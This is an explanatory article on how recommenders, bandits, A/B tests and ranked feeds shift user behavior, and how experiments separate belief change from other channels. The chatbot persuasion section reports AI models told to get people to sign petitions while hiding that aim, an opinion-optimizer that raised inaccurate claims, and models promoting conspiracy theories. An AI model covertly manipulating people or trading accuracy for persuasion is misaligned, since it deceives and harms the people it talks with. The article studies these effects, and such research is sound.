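# How outcome-optimizing systems change behavior without changing minds

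## How a system that measures only outcomes comes to influence people

Outcome optimization is the practice of repeatedly changing a product in whatever way raises some measured behavior of its users, such as clicks, minutes of video watched, return visits or purchases. These measures are called outcome metrics, and they record what people did but not why. Many large websites and apps use outcome optimization, as do the advertising systems that fund many of them.

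Systems that measure only outcomes exert much of their influence through two tools, recommender systems and A/B tests. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as posts in a feed or products in a shop. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) describes the common method, which is to score every item for its relevance to the user, sort the items by score, and lay out the screen so that attention goes first to those with high scores. An A/B test is an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares an outcome metric between them. A learning algorithm inside a recommender and a team running A/B tests are both optimizers, processes that keep whichever action raises a measured outcome.

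Persuasion sometimes changes what people do by giving them reasons, evidence or claims to consider. People also change what they do because a button moved or the next episode started by itself. A lever is any feature of a person's situation that a system can change and that changes what the person does. This section examines the claim that a search over actions that affect people favors whatever moves the metric most per unit of whatever constrains the search, such as page slots, weeks of testing or a penalty written into the objective, and that this need not be argument.

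The search favors the most effective ways to influence people almost by definition. Whether the most effective way in practice is something other than argument is an empirical question that can't be answered from the algorithm alone.

### How the search runs

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a list of actions and learns only from the payoffs of the actions it took. In a contextual bandit, the choice also depends on the situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives online advertising as an example. The payoff depends on the ad and the page around it, and maximizing the expected payoff means maximizing the expected number of clicks.

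Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe a contextual bandit that the American retailer Target put on its product pages. Staff drew up 18 modules, each a row of recommended products under a heading such as "Users also Viewed", and left the algorithm to fill seven slots. It runs like this:

1. The software reads the context: the product's category and relative price, whether it is on sale, whether this visitor viewed it in the past two weeks.
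2. For each module it computes a score, which is the predicted reward in this context plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus gets modules with a short record onto the page now and then.
3. It shows the seven modules with the highest scores, best at the top.
4. It records a reward of 1 for a module that the visitor clicks and 0 for one that the visitor ignores. (The reward is the number that training pushes up.)
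5. It folds the new rewards into its estimates, in Target's case once a day, and later visits start from there.

The system's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action for each user in each situation. In a live test of almost two weeks, the click-through rate was 4.9% higher on the website and 2.4% higher in the app than with a fixed ordering. The policy came to put "Users also Viewed" and "Discover More Options" at the top more often, and "Best Selling New Arrivals" less often.

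The algorithm changed which rows appeared and where, but nobody wrote a better argument for any product. Position matters by itself because shoppers can reach a row at the top without scrolling (Rath and colleagues offer an optional correction for this). Shoppers' beliefs may also have played a part. Shoppers can learn from a row of alternatives that the alternatives exist, and one of the modules, "Save on similar items", includes a claim about price. The test showed that reordering raised clicks, but not how much of the rise came from changes in what shoppers believed.

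A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of taking action $a$ when the user is in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the system. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained one part of YouTube's recommender this way. The situation is a summary of the user's viewing history, the action is a video from a catalog of millions, and a video that the user does not click earns zero. The learner moves $\theta$ in the direction

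$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. $R_t$ adds up the rewards from step $t$ onward, shrinking later ones by the factor $\gamma$ at every step, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. In practice the system recommends something, logs what the user does, adds up the reward and then pushes the probability of that recommendation up in proportion to the sum. A bandit is the special case in which the sum has one step. (Longer sums can reward a system for changing what its users will be like later.)

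Whatever went on inside the person affects the formula only through one number, the return $R_t$. Suppose two videos earn the same return in the same situation, one because the viewer found it worth watching and the other because it started before the viewer could turn it off. The formula gives both the same multiplier because it has no term for how the reward came about. Because their training data came from older policies, Chen and colleagues also multiply each update by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. That ratio depends on how likely each policy is to take the action, not on the viewer's reasons for watching.

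A designer can put something else into the reward if someone measures it. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) tested a music recommender on logged data only. Their reward was 1 for a "like" plus one tenth of the share of the track that played. If the whole track plays, a listener who has left the room adds the same tenth as one who listens closely.

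A company that runs repeated A/B tests needs no learning algorithm. Someone proposes a change, software randomly assigns users to the old or the new version, and after some days the team compares the metric. If the new version wins, it becomes the baseline that the next proposal has to beat. Chen and colleagues report a series of such live experiments, though they changed the recommender's training rather than the screen. Adding exploratory data raised watch time by 0.07%. The correction for old policies did not significantly change watch time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. They then tested a further correction against that version, to account for the page showing many videos at once, and it raised watch time by 0.85%.

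The team kept the change even though it had not moved the headline metric, a decision the gradient formula could not have made. They also read the 0.53% as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment", and they may have been right. But users watched more videos in about the same total time, so they spent less time on each one. That is as consistent with restlessness as with enjoyment, and the experiment measured only viewing.

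### One test of four changes

In a hypothetical example, a company wants more of its app's users to come back the next day, so its team tries four changes, each on its own random group of users.

| Change | Rise in share of users who return (percentage points) | First push from a policy-gradient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message about the app's value | +0.4 | −0.21 |
| Well-timed notification | +1.5 | +0.07 |
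| Autoplay | +2.0 | +0.19 |
| Upsetting item at the top of the feed | +1.0 | −0.06 |

The honest message works only by changing what users believe. They read it, conclude that the app is worth another visit, and return. Suppose that the other three changes don't affect users' opinion of the app, although a real notification would also carry some information. The team has room for one change, so it compares the four numbers and picks autoplay. Nobody intended to avoid persuasion, but the message was the least effective of the four at bringing users back.

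The last column applies the policy-gradient formula to the same numbers, assuming a single step and the usual softmax policy. In a softmax policy, each action has an adjustable preference, and a higher preference means a higher probability. The push on action $a$'s preference is $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. If the learner starts by choosing each change a quarter of the time, the average rise is 1.225 points, and the push on the message's preference is 0.25 × (0.4 − 1.225), or −0.21. The message loses probability even though it brings people back, because the alternatives bring back more on average.

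Small effects are also hard to detect in A/B tests. If 40% of users return anyway, a test with conventional error rates needs about 9,500 users in each group to detect autoplay's effect of two percentage points and about 236,000 to detect the message's effect of 0.4. A team that runs many tests of moderate size will often dismiss the message's effect as noise.

This result depends on the sizes of the effects. A message that added 2.5 points would have won, so the search has no bias against argument as such. When the changes don't compete for the same slot, the company can keep all four. If their effects simply add, persuasion then supplies 0.4 of the 4.9 points.

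### Belief and everything else

In the example the share of each effect that ran through belief was there by stipulation. Real experiments have to work it out. The belief channel is the part of an effect on behavior that runs through a change in what the person thinks is true or worthwhile. Let $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ be the beliefs that a user would hold with and without the change, and let $Y(t, m)$ be what the user would do under condition $t$ while holding belief $m$. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give the split, which in this notation reads

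$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{through belief}} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{through everything else}}$$

This always adds up by definition, because the middle quantity, $Y(1,M(0))$, is subtracted once and added once. But that quantity describes a user who gets autoplay and still holds the beliefs they would have held without it. If autoplay would have changed those beliefs, nobody can observe such a user.

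Estimating the two parts therefore takes assumptions, and Imai and colleagues prove that two are enough. The first is that assignment to the change is as good as random. The second is that, among users with the same assignment and background, belief is as good as random with respect to behavior. An A/B test guarantees only the first. In the experiment they use as an example, 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the rally presented as a threat to public order rated public order as more important and, on average, tolerated the rally less. A student's politics could shape both answers, so these results don't establish that the first led to the second. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) adds that experimenters cannot enforce the second assumption even by randomizing, and that the two parts cannot be separated without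 further assumptions if the change itself alters something that affects both belief and behavior. A change to an app could do this by altering users' mood.

There can also be more than one correct way to split the effect. Suppose a notification raises the share of users who think an app is useful from 50% to 60%. Without the notification, 30% of doubters and 40% of believers return. With it, 32% of doubters and 52% of believers do. If users are otherwise alike, the notification raises the overall return rate by 9 points. The extra believers account for 2 of those points when calculated with the return rates under the notification, but only 1 point with the rates without it. The two results differ because the notification has a larger effect on believers than on doubters. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) restates a finer decomposition by the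 statistician Tyler VanderWeele that reports such interactions separately. Here it would attribute 2 points to the notification alone, 1 to belief alone, and 6 to the two in combination.

Researchers often check only whether the treatment moved the average belief. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, prove that this check alone can neither establish the belief channel nor rule it out. Suppose autoplay convinces a tenth of users that the app is good and another tenth that it is junk, so the average does not move. If the first group returns as a result, and the second group would have stayed away anyway, the whole rise in use came through belief. The check can rule the channel out only if the treatment does not move different people's beliefs in opposite directions. A finding that behavior changed and average belief did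 not is therefore evidence for other channels to the extent that this condition is plausible, which it sometimes is.

A similar problem arises when one action bundles several influences. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) mentions a canvasser who gives a voter information about the polls and also exerts some social pressure by standing on the doorstep. Likewise, a notification that a friend has replied both informs the user and interrupts them.

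A simulation can hold a person's beliefs fixed while other influences on their behavior change. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) simulates a person who repeatedly decides whether to do physical therapy and knows the true odds that it will help. A software agent can make the person briefly more patient, make the exercise feel less burdensome, or do nothing, and each intervention reduces the agent's reward. The paper's formula for the value of persisting can be used to isolate the effect of patience. Suppose a patient is four certain steps from a goal worth 10, each session subtracts 1, and quitting is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). If the patient values each step into the future at half the one before, persisting is worth −1.25, and the patient quits. If the fraction is nine tenths, persisting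 is worth +3.12, and the patient exercises. The facts and the patient's understanding of them are the same in both cases. The model shows that an intervention can in principle work entirely without changing beliefs, but because the people are simulated and the purpose is benign, it doesn't show how large this effect is in an actual app.

### Discovered, designed or selected

When a metric goes up, it matters who or what found the lever, and whether there was a lever at all.

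An algorithm sometimes discovers a way to influence people that no person proposed. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine a recommender that steers users into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have put hours into. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. They say a system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior raises its reward in training, and a system that can easily influence people will often have such incentives. They add that a system may never act on an incentive, because it lacks the data or training or because it settled on another strategy that was good enough. Target's bandit is a modest real example, in which staff chose the modules and the algorithm found the order.

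Engineers deliberately design other means of influence, such as autoplay. They knew what autoplay did when they built it, and the test only gave the company a reason to keep it. The pressure from the metric is the same in both cases, but evidence that a designed feature works is not evidence that an algorithm would have found it unaided.

Sometimes the metric rises because it now covers different people. Say that 40 of an app's 100 users return each day, and the company doubles its notifications. Twenty of the 60 who were not returning get annoyed and delete the app. The return rate among current users rises from 40% to 50%, because the same 40 people are now counted out of 80. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that economists ordinarily face this problem, because people sort themselves and do not receive treatments at random. An A/B test protects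 against it only if the team counts everyone it assigned, including those who left.

The set of available actions limits a system's levers, especially those it discovers. The Facebook notification system that Rawat describes decides only whether to send or drop each candidate notification. Its reward is a weighted sum of business metrics and can include a penalty for sending. Such a system can learn whom to interrupt and when, but not how to word a notification better, because it cannot change the wording. The bandit in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) has the opposite limits. It chooses among five push messages on a large consumer marketplace, so any lever it discovers will be a message. The same applies to the four types of message in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025).

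Carroll and colleagues list restricting a system's actions as one way to remove its incentive to influence people. This is easier when the system has five possible actions than when it chooses from a catalog of millions of items, where nobody has labeled the ones that hold people's attention by upsetting them. Action sets also tend to grow. Rath and colleagues say a later version could arrange modules such as the product image, the reviews and the add-to-cart button. A system optimizing for the same count of clicks would then determine how soon a shopper reads other buyers' opinions and how easily the shopper can buy without reading them.

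## Experiments that measure belief and behavior separately

Some experiments randomly assign people to a treatment, then measure both what they think and what they do. The most direct of these used chatbots instructed to persuade. They are a demanding test of the idea that behavior can change without minds changing, because we would most expect action to follow belief in a conversation full of arguments.

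### Petitions and opinions about them

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as animal welfare and electoral reform, and then chatted with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model had instructions to get the participant to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants served as a control group and discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone then rated the petition again and could sign it. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant opened a separate web page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to emails from the organization behind the petition.

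The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). In the first, participants also gave the organization 8 pence more of their study bonus and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. Opinions also shifted in the second experiment, where support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

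Support for a petition is part of what a person thinks worthwhile, so a rise in support that leads to a signature belongs to the belief channel. To test for this, the researchers compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three sets of instructions) and eight persuasion strategies in the second. If people signed because their support had risen, the versions that raised support most should also have raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. Neither differs detectably from zero.

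The eight strategies ranked as follows by their effect on signing.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Draw out a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation, identity labeling, anticipated regret, information about impact | Stir empathy and outrage; describe the person as someone who acts on their values; have them imagine regretting inaction; show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
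| Information about the issue | Supply facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Of the eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue ranked last for signing, though it was among the best at raising support. A team that tested the strategies on signatures would therefore choose a different one from a team that tested them on opinions. The first experiment had a similar result. Fact-based conversations raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for conversations with randomly chosen instructions, but both raised signing about equally (by 12 and 13 points, respectively).

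Researchers already knew that facts move opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models and measured only their attitudes. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

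The same team also built an optimizer to maximize attitude change. A second model scored at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest predicted effect on the user's opinion. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and raised the share of inaccurate claims by about two points. Optimizing for opinion change can therefore lead a system to use argument, or at least to make more claims.

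In the petition experiments, participants also rated how much they had learned. The versions they rated as teaching them more changed support more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not lead more people to sign (−0.15 and −0.16).

### Fifteen conditions, then eight

Thousands of people took part, but each correlation was calculated across only a few conditions. For the correlation of 0.05, across 15 conditions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. For the correlation of 0.18, across eight conditions, it runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two experiments still leaves a range of roughly −0.37 to 0.51, so the experiments could have missed a moderate positive link.

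Random error pulls a correlation toward zero, which makes a real link harder to see. The first experiment had about 430 people in each condition, so a signing rate near one half would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. In the second experiment, the strategies' effects on signing spanned only 7.5 points, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. The researchers had committed to this analysis in advance only for the second experiment.

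The contrast in learning is better supported. In the first experiment, the interval around 0.87 starts at about 0.65 and the interval around −0.15 ends at about 0.39, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though the two intervals overlap with eight conditions. But people rated their own learning right after the conversation. Someone who has changed their mind may conclude that they must have learned a lot, in which case the rating is a result of the attitude change and can't explain it.

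A comparison of sizes seems more informative than the correlations. Suppose signing rises in a straight line with support, from nobody at the bottom of the seven-point scale to everybody at the top, and the scale spans four standard deviations. A rise in support of one standard deviation would then increase signing by 25 percentage points, and the observed rise of 0.15 standard deviations would increase it by about 4 points, a fifth of the observed 19.7. These assumptions are invented and fairly generous. Greater support could still account for much more of the effect if it rose mainly among people who were close to signing.

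### Persuading and mobilizing

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not already supported a petition, and raised signing mainly among those who had. Political scientists distinguish persuading people, which changes what they favor, from mobilizing them, which gets them to act on what they already favor. The chatbots seem to have persuaded some people and mobilized others. Supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, but the researchers found that this did not explain the pattern.

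The split also limits what anyone can infer from the missing correlation. Suppose 50 people rate a petition 2, another 50 rate it 6, and people sign once their rating reaches 6.5. One chatbot moves the opponents from 2 to 4, which raises the average rating by 1 point, but nobody signs. If another chatbot instead moves the supporters from 6 to 6.5, the average rises by only a quarter of a point, and 50 people sign. The chatbot that changed opinions less gets all the signatures, even though everyone who signed did so because their opinion changed.

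Mobilizing can also give people reasons to act. Someone who already wants more protection for trees may sign after learning that signing takes a minute, or that organizers expect the petition to matter. These new beliefs are sensible reasons to sign, but a question about support for the petition would probably miss them. Other strategies are harder to explain by changes in belief. Helping a supporter decide when, where and how to sign need not give them any new reason to sign, and it was the most effective strategy apart from the combination. But its lead over facts about the issue was five points. A chatbot that helps with planning also has to talk about the cause, so the experiments can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of discussing it.

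Beliefs can also change without a corresponding change in behavior. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants then wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, but arguments for it had little, perhaps because people don't want to post something they only half believe.

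### Donations and facts about impact

In June 2026, two months after the petition results, a team with several of the same members reported experiments that at first seem to conflict with those results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text chats about UK policy. The models changed opinions more than every group they faced, including elite debaters and professional canvassers, whom they beat by 5.9 points. Across 13 conditions, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the AI was limited to the length and speed of human messages, its claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then received coaching.

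The team then tried to raise money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Some participants chatted with a canvasser and others with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

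Facts did the least to increase petition signatures, while a chatbot that used facts raised more than three times as much as professionals did. These findings are compatible, mainly because the facts concerned different things. Evidence that child poverty is widespread bears on whether the cause deserves support, but someone who already supports the cause may still not believe that a donation is worth making, and evidence about what a pound buys addresses that belief. In the petition experiments, information about impact was a separate strategy and ranked somewhere in the middle, so there is no sign that it works better than other tactics.

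The donation experiment could not isolate the effect of strategy either, because every AI fundraising conversation used the same one. It compared a machine with people, who also differ in speed and message length. The 89% figure describes opinions, not donations. In a questionnaire, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven possible mechanisms. The largest gap was for help with planning, although the instructions concerned impact. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who feel convinced may rate their partner higher on everything.

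In September 2026 the team contacted participants again. The AI's effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus, and their earlier conversations with the AI or canvassers had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave. If the AI had convinced people for good that this charity was worth their money, some of the extra giving should have lasted. The extra giving may have come from a momentary push, or from a belief that later faded, as the effect on policy opinions did.

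Participants in the petition and donation experiments were paid for their time, and giving an email address or part of a small windfall is much easier than voting or getting vaccinated. Payment matters because it keeps people in the conversation. In Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared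 outside them.

Kalla's experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how quiet influence might affect actions. It suggests that getting people to take in an argument can be harder than making a good one. Recommender systems have an advantage there because they control what appears on the screen.

### Feeds with the ranking on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues published the results in 2023. People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average US user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, about a fifth less than the ranked group, according to the project's statement *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (University of Texas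 at Austin). Over three months, the change had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of the project's experiments, in which cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude.

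These results do not clearly show that behavior changed while minds did not, partly because the experiment could easily have missed small effects on the survey measures. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, had forecast effects on those measures of 0.02 standard deviations or less. The standard errors turned out to be 0.01 or more, so the experiment would detect a true effect of 0.02 only about half the time at best. Eckles, who once worked for Facebook, also points to one result that stood out in the unweighted sample, a drop of 0.035 standard deviations in news knowledge under the chronological feed. That is a small change in what people believed about the world, and it may have happened because they were using the platforms less.

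A deeper problem is that the survey questions were about politics, while the behavior was using an app. A user who finds the chronological feed dull may decide that Facebook is no longer worth opening, and stop opening it. That decision depends entirely on a belief about what is worthwhile, but it would leave the person's view of the other party unchanged. The unchanged political attitudes therefore show that the ranked feed did not need to change people's politics to keep them online, but not whether it changed their opinion of the feed.

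Experiments on individuals also can't capture some effects. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, relays one explanation from the researchers, that participants kept seeing posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm still ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that ranking may change what people choose to post, for everyone at once. Its experiment on Twitter found that posts picked by the engagement-based algorithm gave readers a worse view of the other political side immediately afterward, but it is unclear whether that feeling lasts.

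Everyone in the Meta experiment had been using a ranked feed for some time, so turning it off could reveal only effects that go away when the ranking does. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the ranking on and turning it off, in the summer of 2023 and without X's cooperation. The study randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

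Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. It did not change their party identification or their feelings toward the parties. Among people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off changed opinions by about 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, whereas a simple reversal of the first effect would have been about −0.12.

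Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people follow. It showed more posts by conservative activists, and people newly exposed to it were more likely to start following such accounts. People who later turn the ranking off still follow those accounts and see their posts. In the smaller group that let researchers record their feeds, exposure to the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts by nine percentage points even in the chronological feed. Following an account takes almost no effort, but it may have exposed people to that account's arguments for weeks.

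As the researchers acknowledge, this explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways that also made them easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the study did not measure traits such as a wish for control. Still, the result undermines any argument, based on the Meta experiment, that ranking had never affected people's views.

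The X experiment is evidence for the belief channel. In a reaction collected by Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the effects arise through engagement and amplification "rather than through direct ideological persuasion". This seems right about the system's objective, since nobody has shown that X's algorithm was optimized to persuade anyone. But the posts it moved up contained claims, and reading them is the most likely way for someone to come to think worse of a foreign president. The changes in opinion look like a by-product of ranking for engagement. It is unclear whether they also helped raise engagement, and an obvious alternative explanation is that the ranked feed also contained many more entertainment posts.

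### When attitudes stay put

Finding no change in an attitude doesn't show that beliefs stayed the same, however large the sample. An average can hide opposite changes in different people, as Blackwell and colleagues proved, and a survey can ask about the wrong belief, which may have happened in both the petition and the Meta experiments.

Even if no belief changed, people's reasons for signing could still explain much of the effect. Suppose a supporter meant to sign a petition, forgot, and signs after a reminder. Their beliefs about the cause haven't changed, so the belief channel contributes nothing to the effect. Yet the reminder worked only because they already thought the petition was good, and it would not have moved an opponent to sign. In the previous section's formula, the part of the effect that doesn't run through belief change has two terms, and the prior belief $M(0)$ appears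 in both. The concentration of signing among prior supporters looks much like this example.

Two notifications might raise return visits equally without changing anyone's opinion of an app, one by reminding people of something they wanted to do and the other by catching them when they are too tired to put the phone down. That difference matters for judging a system as well as for explaining it, but an experiment that measures only belief and behavior would record the same result for both. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to ask what people had wanted beforehand and whether they were glad afterward that they had returned.

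## Attention: what people see and what it crowds out

People can respond only to what they notice, and the order of items in a feed affects which ones they consider. Time spent on the feed also leaves less time for other things.

### How a feed puts posts in order

The social network X released the code behind its main feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). By X's own description, the system first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and others from a pool of posts across the network. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in various ways. The newsletter helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, counts 19 predictions, among them likes, replies, clicks and the time the user will spend on the post. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

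$$S_u(i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(i, u)$$

Here $p_k(i,u)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on seeing item $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that action. (Time spent enters as an amount, not a probability.) *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from another newsletter, codepointer, explains that four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if the user seems likely to block its author. Later steps lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The posts with the highest final scores go to the top.

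Suppose a feed has three candidates and predicts three actions for each: a click, a long view and a reply. Clicks and long views each have a weight of 1. The table shows the scores when replies also have a weight of 1, and when the company raises that weight to 5. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Click | Long view | Reply | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
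| Friend's question | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 (third) | 0.80 (first) |
| Celebrity headline | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.51 (second) | 0.55 (third) |
| Cooking video | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.67 (first) | 0.75 (second) |

Changing only the reply weight moves the friend's question from last place to first. The question overtakes the video once the weight passes 4.375, the point where 0.30 + 0.10*w* equals 0.65 + 0.02*w*. A user who looks only at the top item now sees a question instead of a recipe, although neither the posts nor the user's tastes have changed. A company can choose the weight by A/B test.

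According to codepointer, the model in X's code scores each candidate post independently of the others. Apart from the adjustment for repeated authors, the score therefore doesn't account for what a post pushes off the screen. It also doesn't account for what the user would be doing if the app were closed.

### Hotels in random order

Posts at the top of a feed get more attention, but they are also the posts that the system predicted people would like. To separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, someone has to shuffle the list. The travel site Expedia did this for some of its customers in 2012 and 2013. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analyzed 166,036 hotel searches from that period, about a third of which returned hotels in random order.

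In the shuffled lists, hotels in the top five places were about six percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels far down the page. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 6.7% of clicks ended in a booking, and the estimated advantage of the top five places was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point. When Expedia used its own ranking, the top hotels got both more clicks and more bookings per click, because the better matches were at the top. Studying only those searches would have led researchers to overestimate the effect of position.

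Ursu tested whether people click on the first hotel because they take its position as a sign of quality, which would be a change in belief. On some pages, an ad for an unnamed discounted hotel filled a fixed slot, such as the fifth, and pushed the next hotel down a place regardless of its quality. That hotel got fewer clicks. Ursu concludes that a high position makes a hotel easier to inspect but does not raise people's expectations of it. The ad may have drawn some of the clicks itself, so the test isn't conclusive. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) puts the average effect of position at $1.92, whereas earlier work without random ordering produced estimates as high as $35.

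The data include only searches in which someone clicked on at least one hotel, so they miss people who saw a shuffled list and gave up. Among the remaining people, the ranking determined which hotels they considered but apparently didn't change how they judged them. A traveler who books the top hotel may have good reasons, learned from the hotel's own page. Part of the ranking's effect on bookings therefore comes from the beliefs travelers form about the hotels they look at, even though the ranking itself contains no argument for any hotel.

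The same pattern may not hold in a feed. Expedia earns a commission when a traveler books, so a poor match at the top wastes the slot. Companies that run feeds often measure viewing itself, so a video at the top can add to watch time while the viewer is still deciding whether it is any good.

### Editors and search engines

Newspaper editors also choose what goes on the front page, and a search engine that didn't rank its results would be useless. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept this point. Beyond a certain scale, they argue, limited attention makes curation necessary, and whoever controls the curation gains influence. They then ask whose aims the order serves. If $u(\phi_n)$ is the value to the user of the item in place $n$, the value of the whole order is

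$$U = \sum_n \delta_n \, u(\phi_n)$$

where $\delta_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, because people pay less attention to lower items. A common choice is $1/\log_2(n+1)$, which gives the first three places weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5.

Suppose that the user in the earlier example values the video at 4, the friend's question at 2 and the headline at 1. Showing them in that order is best for this user and is worth 5.76. The order under a reply weight of 1 is worth 5.63, or 98% of the best, and the order under a reply weight of 5 is worth 5.02, or 87%. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this percentage "pull". A second measure, "push", is how much of the attainable value goes to someone who wants to be seen, such as an advertiser. A good editor or search engine can score high on pull even though it constantly directs people's attention.

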